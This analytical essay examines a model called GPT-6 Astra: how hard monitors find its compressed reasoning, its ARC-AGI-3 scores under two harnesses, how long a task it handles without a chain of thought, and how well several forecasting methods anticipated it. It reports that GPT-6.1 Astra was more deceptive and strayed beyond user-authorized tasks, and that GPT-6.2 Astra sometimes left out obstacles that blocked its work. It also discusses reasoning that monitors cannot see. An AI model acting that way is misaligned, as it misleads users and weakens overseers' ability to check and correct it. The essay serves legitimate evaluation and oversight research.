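UK AISI could usually follow Astra's raw reasoning, but found it more compressed than Sol's, with more unclear phrases. Customers normally see only summaries of the reasoning. On long simulated cyber tasks, up to 80% of these summaries were missing, so an outside evaluator who relied on them would have had little to read.

The cause is in dispute. Pachocki had said that monitoring might become harder for reasons other than architecture, and some evidence supports him. Davies and Bearman note that Google DeepMind calls Gemini 4 Argon "more challenging" to monitor than past models, and that Anthropic has raised similar concerns about its most powerful models. Neither company is known to use loops, though neither publishes its full designs. OpenAI also found that Astra's control over its chain of thought grew during reinforcement learning, while the architecture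 stayed the same.

But that last finding doesn't rule out an effect of architecture. A deeper model may have more to gain from learning to reason silently, and reinforcement learning may be how it learns to do so. Sheffield and colleagues consider the cause unclear but think the public evidence is consistent with greater depth being a significant part of it. OpenAI could separate the two explanations by giving a looped and an unlooped model the same training and comparing them at several points during it.

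### The jump on ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal by acting. Raschka gives the scores from OpenAI's launch as 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 99.9% for Astra. The two models seem to have played under different conditions, so their scores may not be directly comparable.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains the two setups. The standard setup is the same for every company's models and lets a model keep only the notes it chooses to carry forward. The provider adapter uses OpenAI's own tools to preserve the model's hidden reasoning between turns and to condense long conversations. Astra scored 62.7% on the standard setup and 99.9% with the adapter. ARC Prize calls the hidden reasoning "opaque" because outsiders cannot see it, but it may be ordinary written reasoning that OpenAI keeps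 private, so the label is not evidence of latent reasoning.

Sol's 7.8% apparently came from a setup without the adapter. In kibae's discussion thread *GPT-6 Astra*, a commenter quoted a scorecard note with an estimate of about 30% for Sol on the setup OpenAI had used for Astra.

| | Without the adapter | With the adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | About 30% (estimate) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |

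On these figures, Astra scored 55 points higher than Sol in one column and about 70 points higher in the other. Both gains are real, but part of the 92-point gap between the published scores comes from a better setup.

The setup mattered most when Astra did little explicit reasoning. At the low reasoning setting, it scored 17.5% with the standard setup and 98.0% with the adapter. The standard setup, a general-purpose harness, discarded information that the model could use.

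The remaining gain cannot be attributed to architecture alone. OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, mentions "big bets across pre-training, reinforcement learning, and alignment", and the model may also have been larger or had more training compute. On 22 September OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol, a smaller model trained with the same types of data and methods as Astra. OpenAI rated it High in cybersecurity, the same as GPT-5.6 Sol. The new training data and methods were therefore not enough by themselves to produce a Critical model, but size, looping or both could have made the difference.

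Astra's gains on other benchmarks were much smaller. Raschka notes that Astra leads the independent Artificial Analysis index of coding agents, but not by a large margin. A forecaster who looked only at that index would have called Astra an ordinary improvement.

### Task length without a chain of thought

The closest thing to a natural experiment is a measurement that began before Astra and continued afterwards. *Think Fast* (Gould, Ward and colleagues, June 2026) estimated how long a task models can do without writing any reasoning, using the same kind of 50% time horizon as METR. If looping lets a model do more between tokens, the effect should appear most directly in these horizons.

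The group fitted a trend to models from 2019 to April 2026. Its median forecast was that horizons could exceed 7 minutes by 2028, and it expected them to reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. These two points imply a doubling time of roughly 11 to 17 months, depending on when the decade is taken to end. Extrapolating the same growth back to September 2026 gives a horizon of about 2.6 to 3.7 minutes.

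GPT-5.6 Sol fits this trend well. UK AISI tested both models on competition mathematics instead of the group's own tasks. It put Sol's horizon at 3.6 minutes and Astra's at 30.9 minutes, 8.6 times as long.

The group then ran Astra on the original tasks. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* puts the horizon between 8 minutes and 1 hour, and probably between 15 and 40 minutes. The range is wide because the set has too few long tasks, and Astra solved nearly everything in it. Astra does not fit the trend. Even a horizon of 8 minutes would have come more than a year earlier than the trend predicted, and one of about 30 minutes more than three years earlier.

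| Source | Date | 50% horizon without a chain of thought |
|---|---|---|
| *Think Fast* trend, run backwards | September 2026 | About 2.6 to 3.7 minutes |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (UK AISI, mathematics) | Measured 2026 | 3.6 minutes |
| GPT-6 Astra (UK AISI, mathematics) | September 2026 | 30.9 minutes |
| GPT-6 Astra (*Think Fast* tasks) | After release | Probably 15 to 40 minutes |
| *Think Fast* forecast | By 2028 | Over 7 minutes |
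| *Think Fast* forecast | End of the decade | 30 minutes |

UK AISI warns that its estimate may be too high if some of the problems were in Astra's training data. This is unlikely to explain the whole result, because a different set of tasks produced a similar estimate.

Astra's scores also depended on the kind of task, and were much higher on tasks that require one step after another, such as looking up an item that points to a second, which points to a third. *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning* describes a less systematic test of the same ability, using questions whose answers depend on a chain of facts. Sol did badly on all the selected examples, while Astra was good at some, fair at others and bad at the rest. The software reported that Astra had used no reasoning tokens. A reader commenting on *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* called the model's skills without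 a chain of thought unusually lopsided.

The looping explanation predicts better performance on serial tasks, so this result is the strongest public evidence that Astra's design matters. However, it comes from comparing two models that differ in many ways. Horizons without a chain of thought had also already been growing for years, while Sheffield and colleagues found that depth barely changed in open-weight models over recent years. If closed models were similar, size or training drove most of the earlier growth, and a bigger change in either could have helped cause the jump.

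It is too early to say whether the jump has changed the rate of growth because, as with the first reasoning models, there is only one new data point. The same reader worried that horizons might reach a couple of hours within a year. That would require growth to continue at closer to Astra's pace. If growth instead returns to the old rate after this single jump, the horizon would reach only about an hour.

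### What each method would have predicted

A forecaster who compared Astra with earlier GPT models would have started from Sol, which OpenAI had rated High in cybersecurity and biology and below High in self-improvement. Carrying those ratings over to Astra would have been right for biology and self-improvement but too low for cybersecurity. The forecaster would also have expected a time horizon of a few minutes without a chain of thought, and little change in how well monitors could follow the model's reasoning. This forecast is a reconstruction, but OpenAI did decide in late 2025 to treat every future model as potentially High in cybersecurity. That decision was correct, but it did not anticipate a model above High.

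Comparing Astra with other models worked better once it existed and could be tested. Under the European similarity rule, for instance, its cyber scores would have ruled out treating it as equivalent to Sol, whatever anyone believed about its architecture.

The *Think Fast* trend is the only numerical forecast here published in advance, and it was more than three years too slow. It relied on the assumption that whatever had been improving models would keep improving them at about the same rate. A forecaster who had known about the loops in June could have widened the range upwards, but the trend gave no reason to.

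Before it launched its benchmark, ARC Prize also said that even an AI that solved the games might need many more actions than a person, because it would explore more. With the provider adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the typical person on 96% of levels. ARC Prize based this prediction on an idea about how models solve problems, so reasoning from causes failed here as well.

Of the three methods, only a depth calculation could have taken the change in design into account. Brown-Cohen and his colleagues published theirs in March 2026, and OpenAI could have applied it before training Astra. Nobody outside the company could have, because Pachocki gave his figure after the model existed, and it was after its release that Sheffield and colleagues estimated a twofold or threefold increase. This forecast is therefore a reconstruction too.

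The calculation would have correctly shown the direction of the effect. If depth grows by 22% a year under ordinary scaling, doubling it amounts to about three and a half years of growth at once. An evaluator who saw that before training would have had good reason to expect more unwritten reasoning and to plan extra tests of monitoring. But the calculation could not have shown the size of the effect, because that depends on the task. When steps must be done strictly in order, doubling the depth at most doubles the number a model can do, but it can lengthen the list of swaps the model can track by a factor of thousands. Nobody could have used the calculation to predict a horizon of 30 minutes, let alone a successful attack on a browser.

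| Method | Made in advance? | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol | No, reconstructed | High in cybersecurity and biology, below High in self-improvement | Critical in cybersecurity, otherwise correct |
| *Think Fast* trend | Yes, June 2026 | About 3 minutes in September 2026, 30 minutes by the end of the decade | Probably 15 to 40 minutes in September 2026 |
| Depth calculation | No, reconstructed | More unwritten reasoning, by an unknown amount | Correct direction |

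The critics' warnings in the first days of September were close to an explanatory forecast. They predicted a loss of monitorability from a reported mechanism before seeing the results, and OpenAI's system card soon confirmed a loss. This is some evidence for their reasoning, but it is weaker because monitors were also struggling with other companies' models. A critic who expected the problem to get worse everywhere would have been right without knowing anything about recurrent depth.

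### GPT-6.1 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra

On 28 September, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that OpenAI had dropped its planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, who leads safety at OpenAI, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests. According to the Wall Street Journal, it was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks that users had authorized. None of the three forecasts above would have addressed these tendencies. The case also shows that a later version of a model can be worse in important ways, even when its developer has just done well on the same tests.

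GPT-6.2 Astra came out in mid-November. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) reports that it scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated workplaces. In two tests it more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked its work, such as a missing file. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026) quotes ARC Prize scores of 70.3% on ARC-AGI-3 with the standard setup and 100% with the one adapted to OpenAI's models. A forecaster who took GPT-6 Astra as the precedent would have predicted those scores fairly well.
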